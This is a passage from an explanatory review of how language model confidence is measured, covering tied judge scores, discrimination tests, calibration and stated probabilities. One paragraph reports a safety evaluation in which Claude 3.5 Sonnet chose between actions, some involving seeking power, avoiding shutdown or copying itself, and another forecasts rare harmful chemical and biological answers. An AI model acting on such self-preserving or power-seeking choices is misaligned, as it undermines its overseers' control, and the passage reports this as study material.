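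Ties also explain nearly all of the overall improvement. For GPT-4o, replacing half a point with 0.72 points on 17% of the comparisons should add 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 7.1. Wang and colleagues confirm that the two methods were about equally accurate where the most likely scores did not tie.

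Even on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the judges' most likely scores still tied in 20% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole number on the same scale produced ties in only 3% and 7%. In most cases where the most likely scores tied, the judges' distributions differed, and using only the most likely score discarded that difference.

A related loss occurs when the judge sees both responses in one prompt and picks the better one. Judges often favour one position, so Wang and colleagues asked twice, swapping the order, but the two verdicts could cancel out. In log-odds terms, the two orders push b in opposite directions while the preference for one response stays the same. Averaging Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities over both orders before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

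Both judges date from 2024, so the tie rates may not hold for current models. Choosing by the mean also gave the wrong response in more than a quarter of tied cases, so a small difference in means is evidence, but not proof, that one response is better.

### Decisions about people

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early large study of gaps between matched cases. It tested Claude 2.0, then a current model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers used a language model to help write 70 decision questions, such as whether to grant a visa, approve a loan or make a job offer. A "yes" was always good for the person concerned. They made a version of each question for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts.

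For each prompt, the study took the label probabilities from the model's next-token distribution and computed the log-odds of "yes". A regression then estimated the discrimination score, which is how much each characteristic changed the log-odds compared with a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1.0 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. The study used log-odds because gaps in probability can look artificially small when the baseline is already near 0 or 1.

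Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. Race and gender had smaller effects when the prompt only implied them through a name. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the human feedback used in training may have caused the pattern, or that the model had over-generalised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism, but they tested neither explanation.

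They then added instructions to the prompts. Two worked especially well, one telling the model that discrimination was illegal, and the other telling it to decide as if the personal characteristics had been removed. With these, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, which would move a probability of 0.50 to only 0.54. The decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. The correlation matters because a useless model that gave everyone the same answer would also show no discrimination.

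These results show that d depends on the instructions as well as the model. An instruction aimed at the gap can shrink it while preserving most of the differences between strong and weak applications. An instruction to be generous might have turned every label into "yes" and left the gap unchanged, but someone comparing only labels would have called both instructions a success.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in English and Dutch. It used three ages, two genders and six backgrounds, either stated openly or implied by a name. Again the models favoured women, younger people and African-Americans when the prompt stated these characteristics. The 70 requests were designed to be balanced, but the models were nearly certain about most of them. Only 10 to 29 requests had an average probability of "yes" between 5% and 95%, depending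 on the model, the language and how the prompt gave the characteristics.

The gaps were much larger on the uncertain requests. With GPT-4o, Dutch prompts and openly stated characteristics, the most and least favoured groups differed by 3.70 percentage points across all 70 requests and by 19.48 points across the ten uncertain ones. That is the most extreme case and is based on ten requests, but the gap at least doubled in all eight combinations.

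A gap of 0.8 in log-odds equals about 20 percentage points when the probabilities are near 50% and less than one point when they are near 99%. The same gap could therefore produce a large difference on uncertain requests and a small one on certain requests, so the figures do not establish that the models discriminate mainly in borderline cases. Testing that would require comparing log-odds on the certain and uncertain requests.

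Huijzer and Chen had less success than Tamkin and colleagues in removing the gap. Their best instruction, which combined rules on equal treatment, an expert role and step-by-step guidance, reduced the difference between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. The two results are not directly comparable, because Tamkin and colleagues used an average score in log-odds and Huijzer and Chen used a range in percentage points. An instruction that only made the model more certain about everyone would also shrink the range in percentage points, and so appear to reduce discrimination.

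Fairness tests that check only whether answers are right also miss differences in confidence. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) gives the example of a sentence in which a doctor gives a nurse a present because it is "his" or "her" birthday. Two models correctly link "her" to the nurse and wrongly link "his" to the doctor, but one makes the mistake with high confidence and the other with low confidence. They would be rated equally biased on a test of correctness, though the confident model associates men with doctors more strongly. Sampling many answers from each model would eventually reveal the difference, but would take more computation than reading the probabilities.

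### Uncertain cases are easier to sway

If two cases have the same label, the one with less extreme log-odds needs a smaller change in them to flip its label. In the loan applications at b = 4, lowering both applicants' log-odds by 4 would flip the older applicant's label but not the younger one's.

Earlier conversation can provide such a push. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each question appeared both on its own and after 5 to 50 earlier evaluations. The verdicts in each history were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or balanced between the two. Every condition ran ten times at a temperature of 1.

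Temkit measured uncertainty as the entropy of the ten answers to the question asked on its own, not from token probabilities. On questions where all ten answers agreed, the average shift after a history was about 4 percentage points, or 0.15 standard deviations. On the most uncertain questions, where roughly three or more of the ten answers disagreed with the rest, it was about 13 points, or 0.34 standard deviations.

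Only the size of the effect is safe to use, because the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to its summary, the models moved towards the prevailing verdict, but by its definition of the score, histories full of "no" made "no" less common on average. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 Nano's token probabilities, the probability of "yes" rose after histories full of either answer.

We would expect a larger shift on uncertain questions even if history changed the log-odds by the same amount in every case. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.62, but from 0.95 only to 0.97. So the result does not show that history acts more strongly on uncertain cases. For anyone who relies on the labels, though, the visible change matters more than the change in log-odds.

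Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of a probability. A model with a 7% chance of giving the other answer will still give ten identical answers about half the time, so the questions on which all ten agreed must have included many that were less certain than they seemed. Temkit reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the shift regardless of its direction, but some of that correlation comes from sampling noise. If the true probability stays at 0.5, two batches of ten answers will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average.

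Five earlier evaluations had as much effect as fifty, which fits poorly with the idea that context adds evidence piece by piece. Temkit suggests that the models quickly pick up a pattern and then stop responding to further examples of it, and recommends judging each item in a fresh conversation.

### Failures that a small test misses

In safety testing, the label that matters is often "no failure", and many queries share it. Suppose a developer has two models. On any query, one fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the other with a probability of 1 in 10 million. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly show no failures in either. After 100,000 queries from users, the first model has a 63% chance of having failed at least once, while the second has a 1% chance. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

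1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n almost always contains no cases, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They compared methods for estimating such small probabilities in very small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the most probable one, for tokens with a true rate between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

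Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is common, and weights each result to correct for the change. Extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal activity or raw scores on ordinary inputs, and extends it to the rare cases. Both did better than simple sampling with the same amount of computation, and importance sampling generally did best. But it has to find inputs that trigger the output, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, which might work where such inputs are too hard to find.

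*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied extrapolation to full-sized models. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a failure may have an elicitation probability of 1% or of one in a million. At a large scale, most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

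Their method uses the pattern in those highest values. Each probability p becomes a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −log p for the worst query falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the developer can forecast, before seeing any failures, that the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

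To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could read from the token probabilities. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without post-training.

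The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, including the many low ones that carry little information about the worst case.

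Another experiment came closer to the loan example. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, which cast the model as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. The model chose the bad action only if that action's probability exceeded 0.5, so every prompt in a test could be labelled good even though some came much closer to the threshold than others. In such cases, forecasts of the highest probability in a larger set of prompts missed by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Forecasts of how many prompts would cross the threshold were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

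The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, but a popular model may answer billions of queries. The test queries also came from the same source as those in the larger sets. Real users change what they ask, and people trying to misuse a model do so on purpose, so even an accurate forecast from past queries may be too low for later ones.

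## How is confidence read from token probabilities, and how far can it be trusted?

Tamkin and colleagues could compare loan and visa decisions closely because each answer was a single token with a probability. When the answer is a phrase or a sentence, different ways of getting a confidence from the token probabilities can give very different numbers.

### From one token to a whole answer

For a one-token label, we divide its probability by the total for all the allowed labels:

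confidence in "yes" = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Each term should include the probabilities of trivial variants, since a vocabulary often has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) add these probabilities together in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*.

Dividing by the combined probability of the possible answers can hide how small that total is. If "yes" has a probability of 0.27 and "no" has 0.03, the confidence is 0.9, even though 70% of the probability went to other tokens. The total is therefore worth checking first. When Lovering and colleagues had models finish a sentence with one of two colours, eight models without post-training gave the two colours a combined probability of only 0.30 to 0.54, compared with 0.54 to 1.00 for the post-trained versions.

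For a longer answer we can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is the sequence likelihood. The length-normalised form is the geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = exp((1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. It has only four possible responses, and every word is one token.

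| Response | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The most probable response, "Sydney", is wrong, even though the model will name Canberra 65% of the time. "Sydney" comes first only because the probability of the right answer is split among three wordings. Length normalisation gives the highest score to the least probable response, because once the model has written "The", the other three words are certain and raise the average. The four normalised scores also sum to 1.72, so they can't be the probabilities of four alternatives, though they may still be useful for ranking.

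### Asking whether a proposed answer is true

One way around the problem is to turn an open question into one with a single-token answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first have the model propose an answer, then show it the question and the proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the normalised probability of the token "True". It makes little difference whether the proposed answer was "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", because the model is now assigning probability to a verdict on the answer rather than to its wording.

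Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers overall. But the models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers, and P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt contained solved examples. These examples mostly improved calibration rather than how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. It also helped to show the model several of its other answers to the same question before asking it to judge one, presumably because a wrong answer looks less convincing next to alternatives.

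They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training but were poorly calibrated on new kinds.

### Grouping samples by meaning

Another approach is to add up the probabilities of all the responses that mean the same thing:

P(meaning) = Σ P(z), over every response z with that meaning

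In the example, this gives 0.65 for Canberra and 0.35 for Sydney. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers draw perhaps 50 samples at a temperature of 1, sort them by meaning and count. If the answer is Canberra in 33 of the 50, the sampled confidence is 0.66, with a standard error of about 0.07. Researchers can sort the responses by simple text matching when the answer is the final number in a mathematics problem, but they usually need a second language model to extract answers from sentences, and its mistakes become errors in the confidence estimate.

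The entropy of the grouped distribution is called semantic entropy. For the Australian question it is 0.93 bits, compared with 1.93 bits for the four separate responses, so roughly half of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. Toney-Wails and Wails describe the 2023 work that introduced the measure, in which it did better than entropy over token sequences on two collections of questions.

| Method | Extra cost | Access needed |
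|---|---|---|
| Probability of a label token | None | Probabilities of the allowed labels |
| Sequence likelihood, plain or normalised | None | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer |
| P(True) | One short call per answer | Probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Samples grouped by meaning | Dozens of full answers, plus the grouping | Only the text of the answers |

### Which models reveal their probabilities?

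Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read the probability of every token, but users of a hosted model see only what the provider returns. In November 2025, Toney-Wails and Wails reported that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned at most the 20 most probable tokens at each step. If a label is not among them, we know only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's.

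Reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, often don't return token probabilities. According to Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), most models in OpenAI's GPT-5 and o series did not provide them, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so only with reasoning switched off. Providers change this between releases, so anyone relying on token probabilities should check the documentation for the exact model and setting.

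It may be possible to audit a model's calibration even when its token probabilities are hidden. Some interfaces let users add a constant to a token's raw score. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether a hidden probability exceeds a threshold t. The method adds −log(t/(1 − t)) to the score of "yes" and checks which answer greedy decoding gives. For a threshold of 0.8, this subtracts log 4, or 1.39, so the model still answers "yes" only if P(yes) was at least 0.8.

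Repeating the test with different thresholds would home in on the probability, but it takes several calls per question. Plaud and colleagues make one call per question, at a random threshold T. Suppose the correct answer is "yes". They record a loss of 2(1 − T) if the model switches to "no", and zero if it doesn't. If the hidden probability of "yes" is p, the average loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is

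∫ 2(1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)²

which is the question's contribution to the Brier score. A single call says little about any one question, but the average over many questions is right.

They estimate calibration error in a similar way, with different thresholds for different groups of questions. In tests on four open-weight models whose probabilities they treated as hidden, this method was much more accurate than asking for a stated confidence, and both used one call per question. Recovering the probabilities by repeated tests took four or five calls per question to reach the same accuracy. However, by the paper's error bounds, halving the method's error takes about 32 times as many questions, compared with 8 times as many when the probabilities are visible. The method also needs a task with two possible answers and an interface that allows changes to the scores, which not every provider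 offers.

### From early models to assistants

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of token confidence. It tested T5, BART and GPT-2, which were leading models at the time, and found that their probabilities on question answering were poorly calibrated.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in much larger pretrained models on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. This depended heavily on the format. The prompt had to list the options with letters, so that the answer was one token and its probability wasn't split among different wordings. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Token confidence generally depends on the text before the answer, and calibration improved with solved examples in the prompt as well as with model size. Models trained further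 on human preferences looked miscalibrated, though a single temperature adjustment corrected much of this.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed a similar contrast on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

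Later results are mixed on whether post-training damages the calibration that pretraining produces. Consistent with damage, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an ECE of 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any correction. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in the Qwen3 family, where the post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the pretrained ones across model sizes. Post-training covers several quite different procedures, and a theory of where calibration comes from helps explain why their effects on it might differ.

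### Why text prediction can produce calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that many pretrained models are calibrated, so that when 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time. The paper also proposes an explanation for why this happens even though pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token.

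Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that, on a certain set of questions, the model gives its favourite meaning a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss over the choice between that meaning and the rest is

−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the probabilities of all wordings of its most probable meaning so that they summed to 0.6, its loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a simple adjustment of this kind can always reduce the loss of a model that is miscalibrated over meanings, but never that of a model that is already calibrated over them.

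The next step is an assumption, namely that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Developers monitor the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises, which makes this plausible. (Developers of image classifiers often carry on as long as the number of errors falls, even if the loss rises, which may be why some of those classifiers are badly overconfident.)

Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on the question. The model writes one token at a time, so to make Canberra less likely it has to change the probabilities of "Canberra", "It's" and "The" at the first step. Before writing anything, it therefore needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at Canberra. This requires only the distribution of its own answers, not the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if such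 estimates were available, but they don't prove that training would find it.

The theory makes three predictions:

- Pretrained models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence.
- Post-training that does not minimise the log loss can break this calibration.
- Written reasoning can break it too, because the model often can't predict its final answer until it has done the working.

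The second prediction follows from the shape of the loss. Suppose there are two possible answers and the favourite is right with probability q. If the model gives the favourite a probability π, the average log loss is

−q log π − (1 − q) log(1 − π)

which is smallest when π = q. Now suppose that training instead rewards the model with one point for each right answer. The average reward is

qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)

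For any q above 0.5, this increases linearly with π, so the best policy is complete certainty, as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The researchers included five solved examples in each prompt and sampled 50 responses to each question. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Those with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, although they got many more questions wrong, so good calibration doesn't show that a model is capable.

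Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The cleanest comparison was between three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained to imitate example responses, both trained with the log loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the response that people preferred in each pair. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a DPO-trained model was the worst calibrated of the four versions it compared.

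Pretrained models became underconfident on the mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning. On the easier set, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The easier this was to learn, the better calibrated the original model was. This is a correlation within one model family on one set of problems, but it supports the theory, since finding no correlation would have counted against it.

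The Qwen3 result doesn't refute the theory, which doesn't imply that post-training must harm calibration. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Where people commonly repeat a misconception, a good text predictor should confidently repeat it too. There is now a reason to take sampled confidence fairly literally for a pretrained model that answers directly, but not for a post-trained assistant, whose calibration users need to measure on the task in question.

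### Marbles, dice and cards

With trivia questions, we can check calibration only over a large set. Games of chance allow a stricter test, because we know the right probability for each prompt.

Lovering and colleagues wrote sentences in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles and takes one out. A model that reproduced the odds would give "red" a probability just over 50% as the next word. GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The researchers varied the numbers, colours and phrasing across 165,000 marble problems, and instructed the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers.

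The study measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the true probabilities. When the model's probabilities for the two colours add up to 1, this distance is √2 times the difference between the model's probability and the true probability for either colour, so we can convert it to percentage points.

| Model or rule | Average distance | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the more numerous colour | 0.15 | 11 |
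| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 |
| 100% on the more numerous colour | 0.47 | 33 |

None of the 12 models did better than random probabilities. In a second set of problems, such as judging which species of tree lightning had struck, no model even beat the rule of assigning all the probability to the more numerous option.

The order of the colours in the prompt also mattered. When purple came before white, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple in all 100 examples, regardless of which colour was more common. When white came first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 out of 100. Post-training made the models much more likely to name one of the two colours, but it left their predictions with about half the entropy of the true odds.

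Kensho, the company where Lovering works, later repeated the marble test on newer OpenAI models, with 10,000 examples each. None of the models tracked the odds. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first one mentioned, and GPT-4o still had the smallest average error. The newest model dates from late 2025 and ran without reasoning. Later models may do better, especially if they can work out the odds first.

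Toney-Wails and Wails tested random choices beyond coins and dice, including cards, roulette and Shakespeare's plays. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat always gave a valid answer, but their probabilities were far from uniform, and asking for a random choice didn't reliably help. When the prompt added "uniformly at random", GPT-4.1's average probability for the play it picked fell from 0.66 to 0.20, still about eight times too high. With the same wording, DeepSeek-Chat picked the seven of hearts every time, and its average probability for its chosen card rose from 0.6 to 0.994, when it should have been 0.019.

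For most questions, a model that has learned the answer should put nearly all its probability on one next token. For a random draw, no single outcome is the right answer, so the model's probabilities should match the odds of each outcome. A reward for correct answers would teach GPT-5.2's habit of always favouring the more numerous colour, even when that colour is ahead by a single marble. Such a reward may not be the whole cause, since it can't explain a preference for whichever colour comes first. Pretraining doesn't guarantee the true odds either, since it only teaches a model how sentences about random draws usually continue.

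A single user would hardly notice the error, since "red" is a reasonable answer, but it shows up over many users. Lovering and colleagues give the example of an assistant that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Someone who used a model to assign patients to the two arms of a trial, or to simulate customers, would have the same problem.

The models' token probabilities were wrong, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both described the correct distributions when Toney-Wails and Wails discussed the same games with them in ordinary conversation.

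## How is a model asked to state its confidence, and how accurate are the answers?

Like GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, the post-trained models tested in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) could describe a distribution but not follow it. They could write out the right distribution in a single response, but settled on one answer when they had to make a random draw. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which reviews this result, notes that the problem grew with every stage of post-training.

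Instead of using token probabilities, one can ask a model to state the probability that its answer is right. Unlike the odds of a die, which appear in many books, the probability that a particular model's answer to a particular question is right isn't in any book. How well the model states it depends partly on the wording of the request.

### Six ways to ask

Suppose a model has to read some evidence and label a claim as supported, refuted or unclear. A prompt can ask for its confidence in several ways:

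| Format | Sample prompt | Does it reveal a close second choice? |
|---|---|---|
| One guess with a probability | "Give the best label and the probability that it is right." | Only if there are just two labels |
| Several guesses with probabilities | "Give the two best labels, each with its probability of being right." | Yes |
| Separate second question | "Give the best label." Then: "How likely is this label to be right?" | Only if there are just two labels |
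| Verbal phrase | "Give the best label and say if it is almost certain, likely or doubtful." | Rarely |
| Average over repeated statements | The first prompt, sent five times | Only if the label changes between responses |
| Full distribution | "Give each of the three labels a probability. They must sum to 1." | Yes |

Suppose the three labels have probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 for one claim, and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 for another. Even a model that reported these probabilities perfectly would answer "supported, 0.48" to the first prompt for both claims. Asking for two guesses would show that "refuted" is almost as likely as "supported" for the first claim and much less likely for the second. However, researchers who collect several guesses often keep only the top one.

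A full distribution shows all three probabilities, and Wang and Li used this format for their news sentences and online comments. It also works for open questions. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) asks for up to four candidate answers plus "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a request for a single number lets the model concentrate on the answer it already rates most likely, while a distribution has to leave some probability for the others. The evidence is mostly favourable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that stated distributions lowered the Brier score and ECE on several datasets with a fixed set of answers, especially for smaller models. But on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B did worse on both measures with a distribution than with a single number.

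Asking for the model's confidence in a separate second question resembles P(True), except that the model writes a number instead of us reading the probability of "True". This question can come in the same conversation, as in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), or in a new one, as in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The reason for using a new conversation is that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

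Repeated statements need a rule for combining them. Xiong and colleagues add up the confidence behind each answer and divide by the total:

confidence in A = (sum of confidences in responses that give A) / (sum of all confidences)

Suppose three responses give "supported" with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and two give "refuted" with 0.7 each. The confidences for "supported" add up to 2.6 out of a total of 4.0, so the formula gives 0.65 for "supported" and 0.35 for "refuted". Oddly, five responses of "supported" at 0.3 each give a confidence of 1, because no response gives a different answer. A plain average would give 0.3.

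The more informative formats also use more resources. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) reports the difference for Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. Compared with asking for a label alone, asking for one guess with a probability used 1.7 times the resources, asking for two guesses used 2.3 times, and averaging four repeated statements used 6.8 times.

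### Verbalised sampling

When a task has no right answer, a user can also ask for several outputs and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Verbalized Sampling* to get more varied output from post-trained models, which tend to repeat the same joke.

They trace the repetition to the people who rate responses for post-training, who tend to prefer familiar text. In their account, a response's rating is its real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the pretrained model. Training seeks high ratings, but with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the pretrained model. Among equally good responses, the best trade-off is

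p(after training) ∝ p(before training)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and the distribution sharpens, concentrating probability on the responses that were already common. With γ = 3, the probabilities of two equally good jokes would change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.77 and 0.23.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response with the higher probability under a pretrained model tended to be rated more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model. Some of this preference may still reflect quality, since two equally correct responses can differ in clarity.

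The typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied list. In creative writing, this method, called verbalised sampling, made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one piece at a time. Direct requests for the name of a US state kept producing California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

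That is different from calibration. No state is the right answer, so a probability of 0.1 for California describes how common the response is, not how likely it is to be correct. *Hearsay or Fact?* likewise points out that the original study mainly measured diversity. The prompt matters too, because one version asks only for responses with probabilities below 0.10, which would leave out any close second choice.

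It is also unclear how much the stated probabilities contribute to diversity. Zhang and colleagues got more diverse answers by asking for a list with probabilities than by asking for a plain list, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

### The first large tests

In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared several of these formats on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

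Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the models' conditional probabilities (the probability of an answer given the question). Most of the models did not return token probabilities, so the baseline was sampled confidence, estimated from ten samples per question. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the models.

| Model | Questions | Share of ten samples | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
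|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2 | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2 | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence often halved the calibration error. GPT-4 achieved this with a single guess on the trivia questions but needed four on the other two sets. The extra guesses did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On a measure of how accuracy changes as a model answers only its most confident questions, GPT-4 scored 0.815 on SciQ with four guesses and 0.820 with ten samples. Listing alternatives probably just lowered the model's confidence in general.

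On the trivia questions, GPT-3.5 was worse calibrated when asked for its probability in a follow-up question (ECE 0.131) than when asked for it with the answer (ECE 0.068). Written reasoning before the answer didn't improve calibration either.

Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on eight datasets covering subjects including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. When the prompt asked for one answer and a confidence, most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. The average ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3. The average AUROC ranged from 0.63 down to 0.51, which is barely better than chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people express confidence.

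The two studies found similar calibration errors for GPT-4 but judged them differently. Xiong and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.18, close to the 0.20 that Tian and colleagues found on SciQ with a single guess. Tian and colleagues called the result good because sampled confidence was worse, whereas Xiong and colleagues compared theirs with perfect calibration.

Xiong and colleagues also found a real example of the constant confidence that ECE fails to penalise. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 with written reasoning stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064.

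No format was best for every model and dataset. A second question in a new conversation gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement, while several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Xiong and colleagues also tried ignoring the stated numbers and using only the order of the guesses. If a model draws its guesses one at a time from a distribution P, the chance that answer A comes before answer B is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

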